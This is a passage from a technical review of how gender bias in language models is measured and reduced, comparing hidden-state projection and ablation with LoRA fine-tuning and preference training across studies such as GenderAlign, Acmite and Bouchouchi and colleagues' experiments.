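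Across hundreds of models trained in English and Spanish, WEAT had no consistent relationship with these gaps. For pronouns, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps in models with word2vec embeddings, but none in models with fastText embeddings. For gender and hate speech in English, the correlation with the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets detected) was positive under one method of changing the embeddings and negative under the other. In Spanish, no condition showed a positive correlation for gender.

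Cao and colleagues (2022) later compared 19 language models, mostly versions of BERT and GPT-2, and also found weak or inconsistent correlations. Their study is less relevant to hidden states than it seems. Lum and colleagues point out that two of the tests it classed as internal measures, including StereoSet, are based on word probabilities, which are part of a model's output.

Bouchouchi and colleagues found a strong correlation instead, and suspect this is because they used the same prompts for both measurements. The results of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give this some support, because their clearest correlation came from the pronoun task, where the test sentences and WEAT both concern careers.

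There is also a simpler explanation, which is that the studies correlated different things. The earlier ones compared many models or sets of embeddings, each with one overall score for encoded bias and one for expressed bias. Bouchouchi and colleagues compared professions inside a single model. Both results can be true at once, as an invented example shows:

| | Position along the gender direction: nurse, teacher, electrician | Expressed score: nurse, teacher, electrician |
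|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4, 1, −4 | 0.2, 0.1, −0.2 |
| Model B | 2, 1, −2 | 0.9, 0.3, −0.9 |

Within each model, ranking the professions by gender bias gives the same order in the hidden states and in the text, so the rank correlation is perfect. But model A has the wider spread in its hidden states and produces the less biased text, so ranking the two models by encoded bias would be wrong about which one produces more biased text.

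A correlation across professions therefore supports using a model's gender direction to predict which professions that model is likely to stereotype, but not using encoded bias to choose between models. The weak correlations across embeddings are a good reason not to judge a debiasing method by WEAT alone, but they do not show that the gender associations in a language model's hidden states have no effect on its output. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on top of fixed word vectors, and note that the results could differ for text generation.

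Correlation cannot show whether the model uses the associations, so Bouchouchi and colleagues also removed the gender direction at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their measure of how much the professions differed in the generated text fell from 0.44 to 0.08, which is good evidence that this model uses the direction on prompts of this kind.

Once erasure has set every hidden state's component along the gender direction to zero, any score based on that component is also zero, whatever the model writes. A correlation between such a score and biased output in unedited models therefore can't show whether the edited model is less biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left this type of debiasing out of their experiments for a related reason. They expected it to improve WEAT scores without making the finished systems less biased, because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that stereotyped words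 still cluster together after the gender component is removed.

### Tests closer to real use

Measuring outputs avoids this circularity, but most tests ask for outputs unlike those people usually want from a model. Few users would ask a model to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is worse at maths, for instance. Lum and colleagues call such tests "trick tests". They checked whether the models that appear least biased on a short test are also the least biased on longer tasks.

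Their short test gave each model the name of an occupation followed by "is", and compared the probabilities of male words, such as "he", and female words, such as "she", as the next word. They used 40 occupations from WinoBias, half with a majority of men and half with a majority of women. The longer tasks used the same occupations:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job
- a user persona, which is a sketch of an imaginary customer that designers use when planning a product
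- a short paragraph for people learning English

The models wrote at least 30 texts per occupation for each task, and the researchers classed each text as male or female by its pronouns. They then calculated three scores, where p(male) and p(female) are the probabilities in the short test or the shares of texts in the longer tasks:

- neutrality, the average of |p(male) − p(female)|
- skew, the average of p(male) − p(female)
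- stereotype, the average of p(the gender that is more common in the job) − p(the other gender)

The three scores can differ sharply. A model that always wrote "he" would score 1 on neutrality and skew, the worst possible result on each, but 0 on stereotype, because it would match the stereotype for half the occupations and contradict it for the other half.

Seven models, three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, have scores on both kinds of test. The table shows how well a model's rank on the short test predicted its rank on each longer task, where 1 means perfect agreement.

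| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Texts for English learners | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Among the three Llama-2 models, the 13-billion-parameter version scored as the least biased on the short test. It was also the least biased in three of the nine longer comparisons, as expected from a random pick. Among all seven models, the one that scored as least biased on the short test was never the least biased on the corresponding longer task.

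With only seven models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so these results can't rule out a moderate relationship. A random choice among the seven would also miss all nine times in about a quarter of cases. But anyone who uses a short test to choose a model should have evidence that it works, and these results provide none. Lum and colleagues also averaged the short test over ten different wordings for the Llama-2 models, and the correlations stayed low.

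A model's bias on one realistic task was also a poor guide to its bias on another. The average rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and texts for English learners, and 0.18 between personas and texts for English learners. A model chosen for its balanced stories might therefore write unbalanced teaching material. Lum and colleagues conclude that developers should test for bias in the specific use they intend. They also warn against treating their own three tasks as a ready-made standard, since they did not check them against the varied prompts that people write.

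Bias does sometimes carry over. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.97 between the gender bias of pre-trained models and their bias when prompted to reason step by step. But it used the same bias score before and after prompting, whereas Lum and colleagues changed the task from predicting one word to writing a whole text.

Evaluating erasure requires comparing one model before and after an edit, which a ranking of seven different models does not do. An edit could reduce bias on both short and long tasks even if the short test ranks models badly. DAMA is not an encouraging example, though, because its success on short pronoun prompts in LLaMA 7B mostly did not carry over to WinoBias.

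## How does projection compare with fine-tuning?

In the closest comparison so far, projection and fine-tuning reduced stereotyping on short prompts by about the same amount. Projection also worked on bedtime stories, where fine-tuning failed. When a prompt asked the fine-tuned model for stereotypes, the stereotypes returned, and projection then suppressed most of them. The experiment is much stronger evidence that fine-tuning hides bias than that projection removes it.

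### Gender-swapped text and small added matrices

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make a chosen set of texts more probable. One way to reduce bias is counterfactual data augmentation, which balances the texts by adding a gender-swapped copy of each sentence. For a sentence in which a nurse is "she", researchers add a copy in which the nurse is "he", and vice versa. If 90 of 100 sentences about nurses have female pronouns, the enlarged set has 100 sentences of each kind, and a model that learns these frequencies will give both pronouns equal probability. Careless swapping produces nonsense, such as "He was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize", so the method needs some way to recognise factual gender.

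Supervised fine-tuning instead pairs prompts with the answers that the model should give, for example a gender-neutral description of a nurse. Updating all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. Most of the recent studies therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix M unchanged and learns a small addition to it:

M' = M + (α/r) BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so their product can change the matrix's output along at most r directions. The number α scales the addition. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, setting r = 128 means training about 1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, developers can merge the addition into M or keep it as a separate adapter that software can switch on and off.

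Projection has the same form. Building the projection of a unit vector v into a weight matrix gives

PM = M − v(vᵀM)

which is an addition with r = 1, where B is −v and A is vᵀM. LoRA could therefore learn a projection. Whether it does depends on the training objective, which usually concerns only the model's answers.

### Training on preferences

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The most common version for gender bias is direct preference optimization (DPO). Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025), in *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, write its loss as

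loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

averaged over all pairs. Here x is the prompt, y_w is the better answer and y_l is the worse one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a fixed copy of the original. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original.

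At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the better answer twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the expression in the brackets becomes log 4, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss would be just as low if the better answer became half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely, because only the relative change matters. The formula has no term for the hidden states.

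*GenderAlign* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of about 8,000 such pairs. In one example, a user suggests that it is normal for women to cook at home and that this "just makes sense". The rejected answer agrees and calls cooking a traditional role for women. An early Llama model with no safety training wrote the rejected answers, and GPT-3.5, instructed to be objective, neutral and unbiased, wrote the chosen ones. Human evaluators found that 99.7% of the chosen answers were free of gender bias, but only 50.4% of the rejected answers were biased. About half of the pairs therefore contain no difference in bias for the model to learn from, and teach it only to write a better answer.

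Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on these pairs. On 836 held-out questions from the same dataset, human raters ranked the answers of three versions of the 7B model, giving 3 points to the least biased and 1 to the most biased. The version trained on GenderAlign averaged 2.51, the version trained on a general dataset of harmless answers averaged 1.91, and the version trained on neither averaged 1.58. In the general dataset, 293 of the 3,154 preferred answers on gender were themselves biased.

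The benchmark results are less convincing. The 7B model's bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions fell from 2.2 to 0.3, but its accuracy on BBQ was only 30.7%. Each question has three options, so random guessing would get about 33% right and also produce a bias score near zero. On a pronoun test, the average strength of the correlation between the model's use of female pronouns and the real share of women in an occupation fell only from 0.43 to 0.37.

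How well the training pairs match the task also matters. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite biased Chinese sentences, using human rewrites as the better answers. The worse answers were GPT-4 outputs that kept the bias or distorted the meaning. The researchers scored the results by their overlap with human rewrites, where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.218 before this training, 0.248 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.286 after DPO. DPO on a general debiasing dataset raised the score to just 0.223. But overlap with human rewrites measures bias only indirectly.

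### Acmite and its rivals

A more recent method tries to train against stereotypes themselves, so that the result depends less on the wording of the examples. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, proceed as follows:

1. A language model reads two collections of biased text and extracts 3,953 short stereotypes, such as that women lack technical competence. For each one it also writes a fair version, here that technical competence depends on individual skills.
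2. The model in training predicts the same neutral answer to a task under three conditions: with the task alone, with a related stereotype added to the prompt, and with the fair version added.
3. Training adjusts a LoRA adapter to keep the neutral answer probable. It also moves the predictions made with the stereotype towards those made without it and those made with the fair version.
4. When someone uses the model, a small separate model compares the input with the stored stereotypes. The adapter switches on only if the closest match has a cosine similarity of at least 0.60.

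Step 3 measures the difference between two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only if p and q are identical. If adding a stereotype to the prompt does not change the predictions, the model is not using it.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. BiasDPO and GenderAlign use preference training on different datasets, and SynDebias uses training on synthetic examples. BiasEdit is the weight-editing method that outperformed projection in the *No Free Lunch* study. DSO learns adjustments to the outputs of attention heads and applies them while the model runs. The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability. For both stereotype scores, 50 is balanced. General ability is the average over three tests of science, mathematics and everyday physical reasoning.

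| | BBQ accuracy, ambiguous (%) | BBQ accuracy, disambiguated (%) | CrowS-Pairs score | StereoSet stereotype score | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.0 | 81.2 | 63.4 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| BiasDPO | 80.3 | 81.0 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 67.5 |
| SynDebias | 72.8 | 81.8 | 64.7 | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| GenderAlign | 35.2 | 39.3 | 61.6 | 71.7 | 67.9 |
| BiasEdit | 76.4 | 82.3 | 61.3 | 68.6 | 67.2 |
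| DSO | 73.5 | 81.1 | 63.4 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| Acmite | 77.0 | 82.6 | 59.4 | 68.1 | 74.3 |

Acmite has the best stereotype scores of these methods, but it left most of the measured preference for stereotypes in place. It closed 30% of the distance to 50, the score that indicates no preference, on CrowS-Pairs and 13% on StereoSet. It did somewhat better on Phi-4-mini, a smaller Microsoft model (38% and 18%), and worse on Qwen3-4B (17% and 3%).

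Preference training had the largest side effects. Training on GenderAlign reduced Llama's accuracy on BBQ almost to chance, and each of the two preference datasets lowered the model's general ability by about 8 points. DSO had almost no side effects or benefits on these tests. It is the alternative most similar to projection, but it learns its adjustments instead of subtracting a gender direction, so its poor results are weak evidence about erasure.

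Acmite preserves general ability by keeping its adapter off for most prompts that don't involve stereotypes. Phi-4-mini's general ability score was 73.1% before training, 68.1% with the adapter always on, and 73.2% with selective activation. The adapter switched on for only about 1% of the science and mathematics questions. This design is sensible, but a prompt unlike any of the stored stereotypes, such as, quite possibly, a request for a bedtime story about a nurse, goes to the original model with all of its biases.

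### Fine-tuning and ablation on the same prompts

Bouchouchi and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning and directional ablation on the same three models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B. To summarise the expressed scores for a whole category, such as professions, they calculated

polarization = average of |b − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

where b is the expressed score of one profession, from −1 (always male) to 1 (always female), and μ is the average over all professions. If the scores were 0.8 for nurses and −0.4 for electricians, μ would be 0.2. Each profession would be 0.6 from the average, and dividing by 1.2 gives a polarization of 0.5. The category of sports, which also has gender stereotypes, went through the same procedure, as did months, languages, diseases and colours, which served as controls.

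The fine-tuning used more than 12,000 examples from GenderAlign and four bias tests (WinoBias, CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ). It trained LoRA matrices with r = 128 for three passes through the data. General ability changed little. MMLU scores changed by −1.3 to +0.5 points, and scores on an instruction-following test by −3.2 to +2.6.

For ablation, they computed a gender direction at each layer from pairs such as "woman" and "man":

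v = Σ⁻¹δ / ‖Σ⁻¹δ‖

Here δ is the average difference between the hidden states in a pair, and Σ is a stabilised estimate of how those differences vary from pair to pair. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to parts of the difference that are inconsistent across pairs. They then ablated v at every layer and token.

In Llama, ablation reduced the polarization of professions from 0.44 to 0.08, and fine-tuning reached a comparable level. Fine-tuning worked less well in Mistral. Where it worked, it was partly because the text became more neutral. For example, Llama called a secretary "she" before fine-tuning and "they" afterwards.

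Fine-tuning weakened the gender associations of professions and sports in the hidden states, but they stayed above the level of random directions. The ranking of professions by gender association also remained. The fine-tuned model's hidden states were about as good as the original model's at predicting which professions the original model had stereotyped.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the log-odds of "she" against "he" are w × c, where c is a profession's component along the gender direction and w is how strongly later layers respond to it. If c is 2 for "nurse" and w is 2, the log-odds are 4, so "she" is about 55 times as likely as "he". Fine-tuning can bring the log-odds down to 0.2 by reducing either c or w to 0.1. Both changes give the same output, so the training objective does not favour either. The results for Llama look mostly like a reduction in w, with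 some reduction in c.

A change in w might also be easy to reverse. When Bouchouchi and colleagues added an instruction to use old-fashioned gender roles, polarization in the fine-tuned Llama returned to 0.39. Ablation then reduced it to 0.11. In the simplified model, ablation sets c to zero, so the size of w no longer matters.

### Why fine-tuning failed on stories

The researchers also asked the models for short texts for English learners and for bedtime stories about the same professions. Fine-tuning reduced Llama's polarization from 0.28 to 0.08 on the texts for English learners but did not reduce it on the bedtime stories. Ablation lowered polarization on both tasks, including in stories the fine-tuned model wrote after being asked for stereotypes.

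One explanation is that the training examples were mostly questions, short dialogues and single sentences, so the model may have learned to avoid gender in those formats but not in stories. Neutral wording is also easier in some tasks than in others. After fine-tuning, Llama wrote a paragraph about what "a librarian" does, using "they" throughout. But a bedtime story usually has a named main character, and in the fine-tuned model's story the nurse was a "kind and compassionate" woman called Emma. If fine-tuning mainly taught neutral wording, it would help less with stories, where that wording is less natural.

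Ablation doesn't depend on the format in the same way, because it changes the hidden states for every prompt. This advantage is consistent with the hiring study, in which directions derived from short invented scenarios worked on long résumés.

### Does projection remove what fine-tuning hides?

There is good evidence that fine-tuning left usable gender associations in these models. The associations were measurable in the hidden states and matched the original stereotypes, and removing them suppressed the bias that a prompt had brought back. The evidence that projection removed these associations is much weaker.

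Bouchouchi and colleagues did not train a new probe, linear or nonlinear, on the ablated hidden states to check whether gender information remained. Nonlinear probes usually succeed after linear erasure, as the experiments with LEACE showed. A linear probe might succeed here too, because the direction v is generally not the difference δ between the two means. Suppose δ is (2, 2) and Σ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then v points along (4, 1), and projecting it out leaves a difference of about (−0.35, 1.41), about half as long as the original. A linear probe could still use that difference to predict gender.

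The scoring could also miss bias in the ablated model's text. The model that labelled the texts was told to ignore names, professions and stereotypes, so a story about a gentle nurse called Emily would count as neutral if it contained no pronouns or other gendered words. The polarization score could miss bias too, since it would be zero for a model that made every profession male. This matters because erasure without protection for factual gender pushed translations towards masculine forms. Reporting μ alongside polarization would show whether the ablated model's text shifted in a similar way.

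The test with a stereotype prompt was also uneven because the researchers reported results for the fine-tuned model with and without ablation, but not for the original model with ablation alone. Ablation may therefore have benefited from the earlier fine-tuning.

The return of bias under such a prompt is also not necessarily a failure. A user who asks how people described nurses in the 1950s should get an accurate answer, and a model can retain information about a stereotype without applying it elsewhere. Fine-tuning that keeps this information but stops the model from using it unprompted is arguably better than an edit that leaves the model unable to answer the question. The failure on bedtime stories is more troubling because nobody asked for stereotypes.

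Results from another task show that reducing bias in a model's hidden states does not guarantee fairer output. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) projected a gender direction out of two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that recommended books or films. The edit lowered measured bias in the hidden states in all three experiments, but the recommendations for women and men became more different. Measuring only the hidden states would have made the edit look successful. The edit covered only five layers and ran only while the model read the prompt, so gender could re-enter through other layers or through the generated text.

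The evidence for this contrast comes from one training recipe and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Other objectives might change the hidden states more. Acmite, for example, trains a model to give the same answer whether or not a stereotype appears in the prompt, which should make it harder for a prompt to bring bias back. Lan and colleagues did not test this method against direct requests for stereotypes. Fine-tuning could also penalise the gender component itself, which would largely remove the difference between the two approaches.

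### Associations in models that pass bias tests

Commercial chatbots go through far more extensive training than the models in these experiments, and they also show bias on some tests after passing others. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous BBQ questions they gave it. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word association test. In the version for gender and science, a model receives a shuffled list of school subjects and writes "boy" or "girl" next to each one. The score is

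(share of science subjects paired with "boy") + (share of humanities subjects paired with "girl") − 1

so it runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 paired five of seven sciences with "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects with "girl", for a score of 0.43. All eight models showed the stereotype about science.

The associations also appeared in decisions. The researchers had GPT-4 invent a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then asked which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben, although it overwhelmingly rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people. Bias in decisions was generally weaker than bias in word associations.

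Letting a model reason before it answers reduces implicit bias in some cases. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word association test on newer models. The table shows average scores over fifteen stereotypes, three of them about gender.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
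| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The link between gender and careers was among the stereotypes that reasoning reduced most. Apsel and Jones also tested associations unrelated to social groups, and reasoning did not reduce these. The word "cause", for example, is neutral but often appears near words for bad things. This suggests that the GPT and Claude models had learned to correct answers that look like social stereotypes, while the underlying associations stayed the same. The result fits the view that fine-tuning controls what a model expresses, although the OpenAI comparison is between two different models.

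*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) counts the reasoning tokens that models produce before answering, instead of evaluating their answers. Models sorted names under a stereotypical rule (men with career, women with family) or the reversed rule. In one example, sorting "Steve" took 64 tokens under the stereotypical rule and 192 under the reversed one. Four of the five models used more tokens under reversed rules in most of the ten tests, three of which concerned gender. The fifth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed the opposite pattern for race and gender, probably because the stereotypical rule triggered its safety training. Extra tokens may show that a model associates men with careers, but they could also come from the model checking an unusual instruction.

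Newer models still seem to be biased. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used a word association test on seven models and found significant bias in all of them, with the strongest bias in larger and newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That study concerned ethnicity and dialect rather than gender.

These tests provide limited evidence about fine-tuning. They show what models write, and the researchers had no access to the commercial models' hidden states. None of the tests compares a model before and after safety training, so the associations may have been even stronger at first. The word association test also leaves no neutral option, so a model that must write "boy" or "girl" next to "physics" may use a stereotype that it would ignore in an ordinary conversation. The workshop decisions are more worrying because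 they resemble requests that people might make.

### Data, access and running costs

Projection usually needs less data. A handful of contrasting words or a few hundred prompts can be enough to estimate a direction, while the fine-tuning experiments used between 3,700 and 12,000 examples, many of them written by another language model. But finding a good direction can require more than a word list. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) took its direction from 7,000 pairs of sentences and used another 1,200 sentences to choose the layers.

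That study is also the only one here that compares editing hidden states with LoRA on larger models (14 to 70 billion parameters). It addresses a different bias, which is that models tend to continue African American English in standard English. Adding a dialect direction to the hidden states at four layers improved the match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included LoRA. This shows that editing hidden states can work better than fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that gender erasure would, because erasure removes a direction and this edit added one.

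Outsiders cannot edit the hidden states of a closed model, but they can fine-tune it if the developer offers that as a service.

Fine-tuning takes much more computation than ablation before the model is used, but the two are similar afterwards. It needs a training run, though Bouchouchi and colleagues ran theirs on a single graphics processor. A merged LoRA update then adds no computation when the model runs. Ablation needs no training. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state, it adds roughly half a million operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for the model itself. Its main inconvenience is that software built for speed may not let users intercept the hidden states. Acmite also adds computation during use, because a second model must check every input.

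Neither edit is permanent. Anyone who runs the model can restore its original behaviour by leaving out the ablation step or separate adapter. Merging the change into the weights makes it harder to undo by accident, but further training could still reverse it. Bouchouchi and colleagues tested how well the two edits resist a prompt, but not how well they resist further training.

Projection's main side effect is to weaken the model's use of factual gender. Fine-tuning can in principle treat "sister" and "nurse" differently, because its examples can include both. BBQ's disambiguated questions help with this to some extent, since they reward the model for using information in the text. But fine-tuning's failures are less predictable than projection's. Human raters judged Llama 2's answers less biased after training on GenderAlign, but training on the same data left Llama 3.1 unable to answer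 most BBQ questions correctly.

### Using both

The two approaches seem complementary because fine-tuning can teach a model when gender is relevant, and projection can reduce the associations that fine-tuning leaves behind. Very few researchers have tried them together. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) used both techniques, but for separate tasks.

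Bouchouchi and colleagues came closest to a real test when they ablated the fine-tuned Llama under a prompt that asked for stereotypes. They did not report how the combined model behaved on ordinary prompts or whether it still used "she" for someone's sister. The order of the steps could also matter. Fine-tuning after a projection might teach the model to use factual gender again, but it might also restore the stereotypes along another direction.
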